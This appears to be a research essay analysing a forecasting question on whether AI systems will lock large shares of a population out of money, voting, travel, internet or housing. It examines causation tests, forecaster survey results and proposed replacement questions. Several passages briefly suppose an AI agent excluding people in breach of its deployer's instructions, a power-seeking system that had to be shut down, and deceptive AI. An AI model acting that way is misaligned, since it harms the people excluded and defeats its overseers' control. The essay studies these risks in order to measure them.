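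Anastasopoulos and Lian would reply that the ruler can't sustain this. They describe a cycle in China of tightening controls, public anger and sudden loosening, which they call "threshold whiplash". Their main example is the end of the zero-covid policy. Protests broke out in many cities in November 2022, and on 7 December the government announced its most sweeping relaxation since the pandemic began. But by then officials had enforced strict controls for nearly three years. FRI's tests require restrictions to last between three months and a year, so a backlash can come long after the restrictions have lasted long enough to count.

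People also learn to avoid detection, for example by using coded language or leaving their phones at home. Local officials distort the data too. They may hide unrest to look competent or exaggerate threats to look vigilant. Both make it harder for the system to find real opponents but do little to protect the innocent people it flags.

More importantly, the dilemma applies much less to identification than to prediction. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can recognise known people in controlled settings. According to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, Moscow police have used the metro's facial recognition payment system to identify people who had taken part in earlier anti-government protests. A ruler who wants to exclude a whole category of people, such as members of a minority or men who ignored a draft summons, may not have to predict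 anything if the state has a good population register, as many already do.

### Deliberate exclusion in a democracy

Elected governments can also exclude people deliberately. In April 2025, the US Social Security Administration added more than 6,000 living immigrants to its death records. Employers, banks and public agencies rely on Social Security numbers, so someone falsely recorded as dead can lose her job, bank account and benefits. The Trump administration wanted to pressure the immigrants to leave the country.

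The agency also mistakenly records some living people as dead every year. These people can lose the same things, but an official who made a mistake has no reason to resist correcting it.

The case involved about 0.002% of the American population, and it wouldn't count under FRI's wording at any scale, because nothing public suggests that AI chose the immigrants' names. It is still a useful comparison because it shows how little technology a government needs to disempower people once many institutions depend on a single record.

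The European Union has banned one deliberate use of AI. Since February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited governments and companies from using AI to score people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics in certain cases. The ban applies when the score leads to people being treated badly in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or in a way that is unjustified or out of proportion to their behaviour. For example, a city could not refuse someone a flat because an AI system had marked her down for jaywalking. A bank can still consider her record of repaying loans when deciding whether to lend to her again.

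The ban applies even if the scoring system works as its deployer intended. European lawmakers evidently thought deliberate exclusion could be a harm from AI. But the ban covers only scoring, so it would not stop a government from entering names in a death register by hand.

### What "responsible" could mean

Under four of FRI's tests, AI systems must be "responsible for" the restriction, and under the assets test they must have "prevented" access. FRI defined neither term. "Responsible" presumably means causing the restriction, as when a storm is responsible for a power cut, and a human who approved the restriction may still deserve the blame.

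A common legal test of causation is whether the harm would have happened without the thing in question. FRI used this test in another question, about large companies whose AI systems do great damage. That question requires a panel of experts to conclude that the damage would not have occurred without the AI.

Suppose an AI system blocks 1.5% of a population from their money for a year, and the fixed rule it replaced would have blocked 0.8%. If the old rule would have blocked only people whom the AI also blocked, the AI made the difference for 0.7% of the population, which is below the 1% threshold. If the old rule would have blocked none of the same people, the AI made the difference for all 1.5%. To apply the test properly, somebody would have to run the old rule on the same customers.

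Under the but-for test, AI made no difference if a dictator would otherwise have used clerks to exclude the same people, even if AI selected every victim. But AI meets the test if he acted only because it made repression easier or removed officials who would have refused. So if AI encourages repression, it can also be responsible for it.

A substantial-role test depends on how much the AI system contributed to the actual decision, so it needs no comparison with a world without AI. Under this test, a system that selected every victim is responsible even if clerks could have done the same. But "substantial" is about as vague as "major" in FRI's example of progress in interpretability. FRI's definition of extinction due to AI combines both ideas, referring to events that would not have happened but for AI's substantial involvement.

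### The SCHUFA ruling

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), has dealt with a similar problem. SCHUFA is a private German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When OQ asked for details, SCHUFA explained in general terms how it calculated scores but would not reveal how it weighted the information. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act, and OQ went to court.

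Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects people against a decision about them that rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects or significantly affects them (Verfassungsblog, 2023). SCHUFA's scores were clearly automated, and a refused loan was clearly significant. It was less clear whether SCHUFA had made a decision, because it had only produced a number and the bank had made the formal decision.

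In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing the score can itself be the automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The court relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". The score counts as the decision if it makes someone ineligible in practice and the company relying on it then turns them down. It doesn't have to trigger the refusal automatically, as the National Law Review explains.

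The judges worried that if only the bank's act counted as a decision, companies could avoid the law by dividing the work between them. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes their warning of "a risk of circumventing Article 22". SCHUFA could deny making a decision, and the bank could say that a human had made it. SafeRent made a similar argument in the United States, saying that landlords who used its tenant scores had the final say.

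The court was deciding what rights people have, not whether AI caused a mass exclusion. Its approach still suits FRI's wording better than the other tests do, because it depends on how people use a system's output. However, it needs an added requirement that the system be AI, because Article 22 covers automated processing of any kind. Without that requirement, a fixed rule like those in Michigan's fraud system could meet the test as easily as a trained classifier.

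The same software can then be responsible in one place and not in another. In Texas, Hidalgo County cancelled nearly every voter registration that SAVE had flagged, and El Paso County cancelled none. If Hidalgo's officials had little else to go on, SAVE's flags effectively decided who was removed there, but they clearly did not in El Paso. In West Bengal, judicial officers rejected fewer than half of the voters whose cases they decided, which is far from "almost all". (Whether SAVE or the software in West Bengal counts as AI is a separate problem.)

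### The official who approves every flag

If an official must sign every restriction an AI system proposes, and she approves them all without opening the files, her signature doesn't change who loses access. The system is therefore responsible under the substantial-role and SCHUFA tests. It is also responsible under the but-for test, unless the same people would have lost access without it.

| What the official does | But-for test | Substantial-role test | SCHUFA test |
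|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every flag unread | Met, unless the same people would have lost access anyway | Met | Met |
| Investigates every flagged person from scratch and agrees with most flags | Met for people she would not otherwise have investigated | Doubtful | Not met, because she relies on her own findings |
| Chooses the names herself and uses facial recognition to stop those people | Met only if guards could not have stopped them without it | Doubtful, because the system finds people but doesn't choose them | Not met |

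Outsiders can find it hard to tell the first two officials apart. Suppose the system flags 1,000 people and is right about 950 of them. A perfect reviewer would approve 950 flags, and an official who never checks would approve all 1,000. Their approval rates differ by only five percentage points, so a high rate doesn't prove that an official is failing to check.

The 50 wrong flags are much better evidence, because the perfect reviewer overturns all of them and the official who never looks overturns none. An auditor could test an official by planting flags known to be wrong, much as researchers gave caseworkers in Los Angeles wrong suggestions from a chatbot. If the official approves nearly all the planted flags, the system is making the decisions.

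Rules that require a human signature can obscure who is responsible, because the official who signs an order can blame the system that chose the names, while its developers blame the official. Tech Policy Press describes research that lists over-reliance on automated decisions as one way AI erodes accountability. Its example is Lavender, an Israeli military system whose users can follow its recommendations without much human review, which leaves few ways to contest them. Bakalar notes that AI, like bureaucracy, distorts the picture of who is morally responsible.

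Responsibility can also shift during a long exclusion. An AI system might block an account in January, and a bank employee might discover in March that the flag was wrong but do nothing. On a strict reading, the system is responsible for the first two months and the employee for the rest, so the customer would not count towards the assets test even if she waited a year. If nobody opens her file, the system remains responsible for the whole period, which means the test is easier to meet when human review is worse.

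A ruler's own part in choosing the victims matters in the same way. If he has a classifier select the 4% of residents who can't travel, and his officials sign whatever it produces, the movement test is met after three months. The test is not met if he and his ministers draw up the list themselves and give it to border guards, even if it names the same people.

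## What forecasters said and what an occurrence would tell them

In 2023, FRI asked eight superforecasters and five AI experts how likely its question was to resolve yes. It also asked how likely they would consider human extinction from AI by 2100 to be if it did. On average, both groups would consider extinction more likely if the event occurred.

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People who answered this question | 8 | 5 |
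| Average chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.25% | 16.8% (all 11 experts surveyed) |
| Average chance of a yes by 2030 | 16% | 37% |
| Average relative update after a yes | 13.4 times | 1.9 times |
| Average value of information, as a share of the maximum | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Rank among questions due by 2030 | 1st of 8 | 1st of 7 |

The relative update is the probability a forecaster gives to extinction if the event occurs, divided by the probability she gives before knowing whether it will. The experts' relative update is smaller partly because they started with a much higher probability. Someone who thinks extinction is 17% likely can multiply that by about six at most. Almost doubling it, to about 32%, is still a large change.

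### Who answered, and which questions they saw

The superforecasters all put the chance of extinction below 1%. They had already taken part in a project on disagreement about AI risk run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which says the typical sceptic in it spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and arguing with people who were more worried. For this survey they spent about 20 minutes on each question. The experts had less time, so each answered only three or six randomly chosen questions, and just five of the 11 saw this one.

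FRI had first cut its 75 questions to 13. It kept the administrative disempowerment question because it scored highest on how much its answer might reduce disagreement between sceptics and worried experts. At this stage, FRI used five stand-ins for the experts, mostly colleagues who knew the experts' views well.

The stand-ins predicted the real experts' rankings poorly. McCaslin and colleagues had included one question, about AI systems buying goods by themselves, picked at random from those that both groups had ranked low. The real experts ranked it second among the 2030 questions, so some of the discarded questions might have ranked first.

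### How FRI measured value of information

Let *p* be a forecaster's current probability of extinction, *c* her probability that the event occurs, *q*₁ her probability of extinction if it does, and *q*₀ her probability if it doesn't. The value of information is

*c* × *D*(*q*₁, *p*) + (1 − *c*) × *D*(*q*₀, *p*)

where

*D*(*q*, *p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

*D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero if her belief doesn't change and grows as the new belief moves away from the old one. The formula weights the changes after a yes and after a no by how likely each answer is.

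The most she could learn is whether AI will in fact cause extinction, as if an oracle had told her. That would be worth

−*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

FRI divided each question's value by this maximum to compare people with very different starting beliefs. A score of 5% means the forecaster expects the answer to remove a twentieth of her uncertainty about extinction. In FRI's earlier project, at least half of each group had at least one question that scored 5–10% or more.

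### One forecaster's answer

One superforecaster thought the event only 0.5% likely, but would have raised the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it occurred. McCaslin and colleagues report a score of 25% for this person. The formula gives the same result:

- Chance of extinction if the event does not occur: (0.1% − 0.5% × 10%) / 99.5% = 0.05%
- Contribution of a yes: 0.005 × 0.3666 = 0.001833
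- Contribution of a no: 0.995 × 0.000152 = 0.000151
- Value of information: 0.001984
- Maximum: 0.007907
- Score: 0.001984 / 0.007907 = 25.1%

This forecaster's answers imply a 0.5% × 10% = 0.05% chance that the event occurs and extinction follows, which is half of the forecaster's total chance of extinction. They therefore imply that if AI wipes out humanity this century, there is an even chance that a mass administrative lockout happens first, before 2030.

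The other seven superforecasters thought the event much more likely, at 18% on average, but far less informative. Three would not have changed their estimate of extinction, one would have lowered it, and the other three would have raised it. Their relative updates averaged about 1.

A single forecaster's extreme answer put the administrative disempowerment question in first place. The eight scores average 3.55%, so they add up to 28.4%. Subtracting that forecaster's 25.1% leaves 3.3%, or an average of about 0.5% for the other seven. Without that forecaster, the question would have ranked well below FRI's question about whether extinction-level pathogens will become feasible, which would have scored about 1.4%.

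The group averages are also misleading when read together. On average, the superforecasters in the table gave the event a 16% chance and thought it would make extinction 13.4 times more likely, but no one person could consistently believe both. If someone thinks the event is 16% likely, it can raise her estimate of extinction at most about sixfold. With a larger increase, the chance of the event and extinction both happening would exceed her total chance of extinction. The 13.4 average comes from combining one person's hundredfold update with those of seven people who barely changed their estimates.

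Averaging the probabilities before dividing gives a smaller ratio. If the other seven kept their estimates, the group's average chance of extinction would rise from 0.25% to about 1.5%, a sixfold increase, and nearly all of that 1.5% would still come from one person's estimate.

### Whether to trust the ranking

McCaslin and colleagues checked whether the extreme answer was a slip, such as a misplaced decimal point, and concluded that it was probably genuine. They kept it in the average because an unusual opinion in a small sample may represent a faction in a larger population. That is a good reason to keep the answer, but not to say that superforecasters in general found the question informative.

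The same person had rated an identically worded question two months earlier, when FRI allowed about a minute per question, and gave it a score of 1.8%. With that score, the group's average would have been about 0.6% and the question would have ranked fifth of eight. The later answer may be better, since it came after more thought, but a view that changes this much in two months is hard to rely on. Across all the 2030 questions, the correlation between the superforecasters' early and later scores was 0.03, so the early scores barely predicted the later ones.

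FRI describes the question's rank as relatively robust because the question beat its rivals 83% of the time when FRI repeatedly resampled the answers. But the question could have reached that figure even if it did no better than its rivals without the extreme answer. If each simulation drew eight answers with replacement, which is the usual method, the extreme answer would appear in about 66% of them. A question that won every comparison when this answer appeared, and only half when it didn't, would win 83% overall.

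None of the differences between questions in either group was statistically significant. After correction for multiple comparisons, every p-value among the 2030 questions was 1, so the data do not support any particular ranking of them.

The experts' result depends less on one person. One of the five thought the event 5% likely and would have tripled their estimate of the chance of extinction if it happened. The other four, on average, thought it 45% likely and would have multiplied their estimates by about 1.6, so they too would have learned something from it. The question also ranked first after FRI adjusted for some people generally giving higher scores than others.

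Administrative disempowerment scored highest among the questions due by 2030, but the experts didn't expect to learn much from any of them. Their 2030 questions scored 0.63% on average, compared with 5.9% for those due between 2040 and 2070, a statistically significant difference. Their highest score, 14.7%, went to the question of whether the world will still lack an aligned artificial general intelligence in 2070.

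### Why a warning shot might not raise the risk

In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the study, Will Aldred asked why experts thought a warning shot would make extinction more likely. He accepted that such an event would be evidence that AI is more dangerous, but said it could also frighten politicians, companies and the public into taking the danger seriously. He thought it far from obvious which effect was larger.

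Avital Morris, who co-wrote the study, replied that the sample was tiny and that nobody should read too much into one number. She also suggested that experts might not expect this kind of event to provoke a useful reaction, or might think it particularly hard to recover from. In FRI's earlier project, the worried participants said that warning shots that kill many people or do great damage would make them *less* worried about extinction, mostly for Aldred's reason. Many of these participants were also in the later study's expert group.

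I find the suggestion about recovery plausible for the assets and housing tests, because they require people to stay locked out for a year. If the question resolves yes, a society has had a year to notice the problem and has failed to fix it for at least the required number of people. A deadly accident gives no such evidence about the response. The argument is much weaker for the voting test, because one bad election day could meet it.

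There is also little experimental evidence on how to elicit conditional forecasts or whether they are accurate, as McCaslin and colleagues note. Most research on forecasting accuracy covers events no more than two years away. The survey software checked answers for consistency, and forecasters often struggled at first to give a consistent set.

Their starting beliefs also changed considerably. In early 2024, FRI asked seven of the superforecasters about combinations of four events, including this one. Two had raised their estimates of the chance of extinction about fourfold since the main survey, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, though none of the four questions had resolved yes. McCaslin and colleagues think that recent events or the exercise itself may have caused the change. The change was larger than the update most of the group had expected to make if AI systems shut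 large numbers of people out of banking or voting.

In that survey, the group's average estimate of the chance of extinction rose 10.7-fold if all four events occurred: administrative disempowerment, feasible extinction-level pathogens, a power-seeking AI system that its developers had to shut down, and more than a million unintended deaths followed by a weak response. If none occurred, the estimate fell to about 0.3 times its starting level. The 10.7 is smaller than the 13.4 for administrative disempowerment alone because FRI calculated it by averaging the probabilities before dividing, which gives one person's very large ratio less weight.

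### Public forecasts

Public forecasts of the event have also varied widely. In January 2025, the combined forecast on Metaculus was 7.9%, with a range of 3% to 23%. The price on Manifold was 34% in both March and December 2025.

The Manifold price is very weak evidence, though it looks close to the experts' 37%. Only five people had traded, and the total volume was 65 units of the site's play money, of which a new user receives 1,000. Neither number changed between March and December, so the price held steady because nobody traded, which doesn't show that traders thought the year's news was unimportant.

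A second market, Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, covers extinction itself. In May 2026 it gave a 34% chance of extinction if administrative disempowerment occurs and 8% if it doesn't. Combined with the 34% price for administrative disempowerment, this implies an overall chance of extinction of about 17%, close to the experts' average. The market had only two traders, so the match may be a coincidence, or somebody may have had FRI's results in mind.

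### Did the forecasters have the same event in mind?

In both groups, people who thought the event likely tended to say that it would change their minds very little. The two most extreme respondents thought it unlikely and very alarming. Respondents may have differed because they imagined different events. This is an inference, since McCaslin and colleagues report the respondents' numbers for this question but not their reasons.

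A forecaster who expects governments to use AI for repression, and counts that as disempowerment by AI, should give it a high probability. Its occurrence would barely change her estimate of extinction risk, because she already knows that governments do such things. A forecaster who instead pictures AI systems acting beyond anyone's control should give a low probability, and should change her estimate of extinction risk a lot if it happened.

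The table shows how much this could matter. Both columns use the beliefs of the superforecaster with the 25% score. The broad reading adds a 17.5% chance of exclusion through deliberate use or ordinary error, which is assumed to leave the chance of extinction at 0.05%, the same as if nothing had happened.

| | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Events that count | AI systems beyond their deployers' control | The same, plus deliberate use and ordinary error |
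| Chance of a yes | 0.5% | 18% |
| Chance of extinction after a yes | 10% | 0.33% |
| Relative update | 100 times | 3.3 times |
| Share of the maximum value of information | 25% | 5% |

The forecaster believes exactly the same things about the world in both columns, yet the score falls by four-fifths because the question covers more.

The pattern has other explanations. Part of it is arithmetic, because nobody can consistently combine a high probability with a huge update. A person who thinks an event is 50% likely can at most double her estimate of the chance of extinction if it happens. Respondents could also have read the question the same way but disagreed about how societies will use AI. The superforecaster whose score rose from 1.8% to 25% read the same words both times, so a longer look could have changed this person's interpretation, or the numbers could be mostly noise.

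If forecasters did read the question differently, learning only that it had resolved yes would be a poor basis for anyone's forecast. A forecaster with the broad reading in the table would then change their estimate to 0.33%. That would be about 30 times too low if AI systems had escaped their deployers' control, and more than six times too high if a government had used AI systems to ban its critics from travelling.

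## How a forecasting question on this harm should resolve

FRI's forecasters could interpret the question very differently because it leaves several important terms undefined. Anyone writing a new question can define them, but the existing question needs a different remedy because people have been forecasting on it for more than two years.

### FRI's rules for question writers

McCaslin and colleagues gave their writers a template for comparing possible versions of a question. The writers judged how much of the interviewee's prompt each version captured, how practical it would be to resolve and how much effort forecasters would need to understand it. They also had to imagine how a version could produce a false yes, where it resolves yes for an event the interviewee didn't have in mind, or a false no, where it resolves no even though the feared event happened.

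The interviewers generally hadn't asked how likely each event was, which McCaslin and colleagues later regretted. The writers therefore had little information to use when they adjusted thresholds to avoid an almost certain answer.

Adjusting thresholds in this way can favour milder events. Suppose a forecaster thinks extinction is 1% likely. She gives a mild lockout a 10% chance, and seeing one would raise her estimate of extinction to 3%. She gives a severe lockout a 1% chance, and seeing one would raise her estimate to 10%. By the formula in the previous section, a question about the mild lockout scores 2.8% of the maximum value of information and one about the severe lockout scores 2.7%, so a writer who wanted the highest score would choose the mild one.

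FRI's thresholds therefore don't measure how bad an event is. The internet threshold is ten times the assets threshold, but this may be because internet restrictions are more common, rather than because losing your savings is ten times as bad as losing a messaging app.

### False answers and undefined terms

The most likely cause of a false yes is the lack of a baseline. FRI's tests don't exclude restrictions that were already in place when the question opened, so China's long-standing internet filters might be enough for a yes. Metaculus has dealt with this problem in two ways. Under its rules, a question about a nuclear detonation in a Japanese city obviously refers to the next one, not to those of 1945. But when someone asked whether Facebook would introduce a feature, not knowing that it already existed, Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous. A resolver could apply either approach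 to the internet test.

The question could also wrongly resolve yes if someone mistakes the number of accounts for the number of people, since the assets threshold is a share of the population but FRI's British comparison is a number of accounts.

FRI didn't define "AI system" in this question. In a different question about advanced AI and the decline of social institutions, it specified the scores a system must reach on a set of exam questions. Without a definition, a resolver may end up relying on whether journalists called the software AI. FRI didn't define "responsible" either, and the tests of causation in the section on authoritarian use can lead to different conclusions about the same official.

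A question could wrongly resolve no if a government keeps its system secret. Suppose a government uses a classifier to cancel the passports of 4% of its residents for a year and never admits it. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend the "Clairvoyance Test", which they credit to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. In this test, the writer considers whether someone who can see the future could give a definite answer to the question. A question could pass the test and still resolve wrongly, because an ordinary resolver wouldn't see the secret classifier as a clairvoyant would.

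Manifold's version tries to solve this by requiring reports from "credible sources", but it doesn't name any. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, count "credible reporting" as a vague phrase. They had dispute data for 529,408 markets on Polymarket, a large prediction market, and traders had formally disputed the resolution of only 0.31% of them. But the odds of a dispute were about five times as high when the contract had no identifiable source as when it relied on an automatic data feed.

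The question could also wrongly resolve no because none of the five tests covers public benefits or health care. Robodebt sent debt notices to 526,000 people, nearly 2% of Australia's present population. If an AI system did the same to 20% of a country, the question would still resolve no unless those people also lost something on FRI's list.

### Any test, any country

McCaslin and colleagues explain that joining conditions with "and" narrows a question, while joining them with "or" broadens it. CX's prompt required a mass lockout and harm and an insufficient response. FRI dropped the harm and response conditions, then joined five tests with "or" and applied them to every country. All of these changes make a yes more likely.

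Two calculations with invented inputs illustrate the effect:

- If each of the five tests has a 5% chance of being met by the deadline, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one yes is 1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%.
- If each of 195 countries has a 0.05% chance of a yes in any given year, and the countries and years are independent, the chance of at least one yes in seven years is 1 − 0.9995¹³⁶⁵ = about 49%.

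In the second example, a yes would occur in any one country about once in 2,000 years, yet the chance of a yes in at least one country is almost 50%. This makes the averages from FRI's survey look less alarming. On the same assumptions, the experts' 37% implies a yearly chance of about one in 3,000 for each country, and the superforecasters' 16% implies about one in 7,800.

Countries' risks are not independent, because governments copy each other and banks buy the same software. If all 195 countries always met or missed the tests together, the chance over seven years would be only 0.35%. A forecaster therefore has to estimate how closely the risks are linked. That estimate greatly affects the answer but provides little information about how dangerous AI is.

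The question could resolve yes even more easily in a small country. In a country of 10,000 people, one bank could meet the assets test by locking out 100 customers for a year. FRI avoided this problem in a question about robots doing physical work by including only countries with at least 20 million people.

### Three replacement questions

When a question is too vague to pass the Clairvoyance Test, Metaculus suggests asking several specific ones. For example, a writer could replace a question about whether the United States will decline as a world power with questions about its GDP ranking, its debt and the dollar's role as a reserve currency.

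Administrative disempowerment could be divided by domain, but it's more useful to divide it by how the exclusion comes about. A government that bans its critics from travelling and an AI agent that disobeys its deployer are evidence of different dangers, even if both keep people off planes. The drafts below therefore cover intended exclusion, error at scale and action against instructions. They share these conditions:

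- **AI system:** Software that makes or recommends the decision using a model trained on data. This includes classifiers, face-matching models and language-model agents, but not fixed rules or simple comparisons of records.
- **Cause:** The deployer followed the system's output without reaching its own finding about the person. Signing an unread file is not a finding.
- **Domain:** Money, voting, movement, internet access, housing, work, public benefits or health care.
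- **Count:** Distinct people, minus the number whom the same deployer was already excluding on the same ground when the question opened.
- **Harm:** Because of the restriction, most of the people counted missed a vote, a rent payment, a necessary journey or medical treatment, or lost a job, a home or the money they lived on.
- **Evidence:** A court judgment, a report by a public auditor, regulator or ombudsman, or the deployer's own figures. Where no independent body can investigate, a United Nations report or documents published by two international news agencies will do. The evidence must appear within a year of the deadline.
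- **Disputes:** A panel of five people, named before the question opens, decides by majority and publishes its reasons. If the evidence doesn't establish every condition, the answer is no.

The remaining conditions differ:

| | Intended exclusion | Error at scale | Action against instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts | Members of a group that the deployer meant to exclude, if the system selected them | People whom the system excluded although the deployer's own ground did not apply to them | People whom the system excluded in breach of the deployer's written instructions or permissions |
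| Number of people | 0.5% of residents and at least 100,000 | 0.5% of residents and at least 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Duration for each person | 90 days | 90 days | 7 days |
| Insufficient response | No court or other independent body restored access to at least half of them within 90 days | At least half were still excluded 90 days after the deployer learned of the errors or somebody published evidence of them | At least half were still excluded a week after the deployer learned what the system had done |

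In a national or state election, the 0.5% is a share of everyone entitled to vote, and there is no minimum duration. The response is insufficient if excluded voters had no workable way to get their vote back before the polls closed.

The harm and response conditions restore what FRI dropped from CX's prompt. If a government discovers after 13 months that a faulty AI system has frozen the accounts of 1% of its people, and restores them the same day, the question resolves yes under FRI's wording but no under the error draft. If officials instead leave 0.9% of the population locked out for a decade, it resolves no under FRI's wording, but yes under the error draft if those people were innocent and the country has more than about 11 million residents.

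A single event can count towards more than one draft question. Suppose a ruler uses a classifier to find 500 dissidents and block their accounts, and it also blocks a million other people's accounts by mistake. The dissidents count towards the question on intended exclusion and the others towards the one on error. The others still count towards the error question if the ruler learns of the mistakes and refuses to correct them, because the response condition already covers that refusal.

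The draft question on action against instructions has a much lower threshold because the kind of event matters more than its size. No well-documented case exists, so a 0.5% threshold would make the answer almost certainly no. The draft also doesn't mention what the AI wanted. Metaculus gives a question about whether an AI will "exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators" as an example of one that does not easily pass the Clairvoyance Test. Written instructions are easier to check, provided that they set a clear limit. If a bank told an agent only to "deal with suspicious accounts", blocking them would arguably be within its instructions.

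Deployers who had ordered the restrictions themselves would have a reason to claim that the AI had disobeyed them, so the panel should see instructions and system logs from before the event. FRI's question about deceptive AI uses similar evidence. It can resolve yes if a company's or regulator's fault analysis finds that a system may have acted deceptively.

The drafts allow several sources because a named source may turn out not to publish the necessary data. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had an expert check 100 questions written by an AI system. Three had to be voided because the required data were unavailable. A government shutdown had stopped one source from collecting data, and in the other two cases the permitted sources didn't publish the relevant figures.

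It also helps to choose the judges before anyone disagrees. *types of specification problems in forecasting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a 2016 bet about whether a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly from cultured meat for less than $100 by the end of 2021. Near the deadline, it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as selling something regularly, and an arbiter had to settle it. Both terms are much simpler than "AI systems are responsible for".

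### Six cases

The table applies FRI's question and the three drafts to six cases from earlier sections, using the evidence so far. It treats the drafts as if they had opened in August 2024, when FRI published its report.

| Case | FRI's question | Intended exclusion | Error at scale | Action against instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam's deleted bank accounts | Unclear: the number of owners, their balances and AI's part are unknown | No: a rule and a deadline selected the accounts | Not shown: about 505,000 people would have to have been wrongly rejected by face-matching software | No: banks were following a central bank rule |
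| West Bengal's voter roll | No: it was a state election | No: most of the known rules were fixed | No: the rules were mostly fixed, and judicial officers made their own findings | No: officials chose to use the flags |
| Russia's draft register | No: it applies a fixed rule, and the number of people is unknown | No: the exclusion is deliberate, but no trained model is known to select people | No: the known errors came from faulty records | No: the law prescribes the penalties |
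| Australia's age limit for social media | No: too few people lost access | No: the harm condition is not met | No: the regulator saw no widespread wrongful exclusion | No: platforms were carrying out the law |
| China's long-standing internet filters | Arguably yes | No: they predate the question | No: they predate the question | No: the state wants the filtering |
| Private hiring software in the United States | No if "legally" means by force of law, otherwise unclear | No: employers reject people for particular jobs, not from work in general | Not shown: nobody has counted people wrongly kept out of work for 90 days | No: employers chose to use it |

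Among intended exclusions, Australia's exclusion of children from social media comes closest to a yes. The threshold for Australia would be about 140,000 people. The regulator's two surveys imply that platforms left roughly 83,000 to 200,000 children without any account, though the platforms could have identified some of these children from their birth dates without AI. But few of the children are likely to have missed a necessary journey or medical treatment, or lost a home, because they lost their accounts. A panel might disagree with this assessment if it considered social contact a necessity, but it would have to state that view openly.

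FRI's wording leaves three of the six cases unresolved, and the drafts leave two. In both of those two, the missing fact is a number that an auditor or court could establish.

None of the draft questions resolves yes, even for West Bengal, where millions of people came off the voter roll and almost none got an appeal hearing before the election. That result is right for questions about AI, but it would be a poor measure of what happens to voters. Anyone concerned mainly with people losing access should also ask a version of the error question that doesn't require the software to be AI.

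The drafts can still resolve yes. If an AI system blocked 100,000 people's accounts for a year in a country of ten million, and the harm and response conditions were also met, the cause would determine which draft resolved yes. One covers a minister's orders, another a central bank's mistake, and a third an agent's breach of its instructions.

### What the drafts cost

Few people have answered even FRI's single question on either platform, and asking three will divide forecasters' attention. Each draft is also narrower than the original, so most of the probabilities will be low, and forecasters will learn little when a question resolves "no".

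The criteria are also longer. In Mahrous and Di Pietro's data, each additional grade level of reading difficulty was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute, so text three grades harder would have nearly double the odds. This is only a correlation, and harder text may simply describe harder subjects. Most of the markets were also very different from this question, and many concerned cryptocurrency prices over a few minutes. Still, it would be sensible to put the main conditions in a short summary and the details in the fine print.

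A commenter on the LessWrong post *ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* agrees that the average Manifold market is far too ambiguous, but thinks many people wouldn't bother to ask any questions if every one had to be as precise as those on Metaculus. That is a good reason to tolerate vague questions about everyday events, though it's less persuasive when researchers want to use a question as a warning sign of extinction.

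The draft questions still depend on judgment, because a panel has to decide whether an official really investigated a case, whether a journey was necessary and what a deployer meant to do. This would take far more work than Metaculus normally accepts. Under its guidelines, only administrators can resolve questions, and Metaculus rejects questions that would take them more than about 15 minutes unless the questions are important enough. However, it can assign questions that might be among the most important 1% on the site to a "Resolution Council" of one or more named people. The drafts would need such a council.

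Automating the decision wouldn't remove the problem. Of the three questions in Bosse and colleagues' sample that should have been voided, their AI resolver voided only one. They found that one of the resolver's models tended to accept search results at face value without checking whether the question allowed the source.

Any threshold in the drafts is also somewhat arbitrary. Metaculus lets forecasters predict a number instead of a yes or no, so a companion question could be how many people AI systems had wrongly excluded in the worst-affected country. That would avoid choosing between 0.4% and 0.5%, but somebody would have to produce a reliable number even if too few people had been excluded to attract attention.

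### Interpreting or voiding the existing question

FRI's question is already open, and changing its meaning now would be unfair to people who forecast on the old wording. Metaculus strongly discourages changes after a question opens. Its administrators may still clarify an open question if the criteria conflict or if they can add detail without substantially changing the meaning. FRI should therefore propose an interpretation that settles only what the text leaves open:

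- Deliberate exclusion counts, because nothing in the criteria excludes it.
- An AI system uses a trained model, and it is responsible if the deployer relies heavily on its output.
- The population thresholds refer to distinct people, each of whom must be restricted for the full period.
- A restriction that was already in force when the question opened does not count unless it expands enough to meet the threshold by itself.
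- The deadline is the end of 2029, which fits both "before 2030" in the platforms' title and "by 2030" in the criteria.

This interpretation can't add a harm condition or a test for benefits, however desirable they are, because forecasters had no reason to assume either.

Excluding old restrictions is the most doubtful of these points, because a forecaster who thought China's filters already met the internet test could fairly have forecast close to 100%, and the clarification would hurt their score. But Metaculus's combined forecast was only 7.9%, so most forecasters evidently assumed that existing filters did not count.

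The alternative is to leave the wording alone and void the question if a disputed event occurs. Metaculus annuls a question when the facts are clear but the question is not, and resolves it as ambiguous when the facts are unclear. It scores neither result, which protects forecasters who read the question reasonably but differently from the resolver. Annulment is not unusual, as Bosse and colleagues put Metaculus's historical rate at about 8%.

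However, forecasts are harder to interpret before the question resolves if it might be voided. Suppose a forecaster gives a 2% chance to a clear yes, 10% to a disputed event and 88% to a clear no.

| What the resolver does with a disputed event | Her best forecast |
|---|---|
| Counts it as a yes | 12% |
| Counts it as a no | 2% |
| Voids the question | 2% / 90% = 2.2% |

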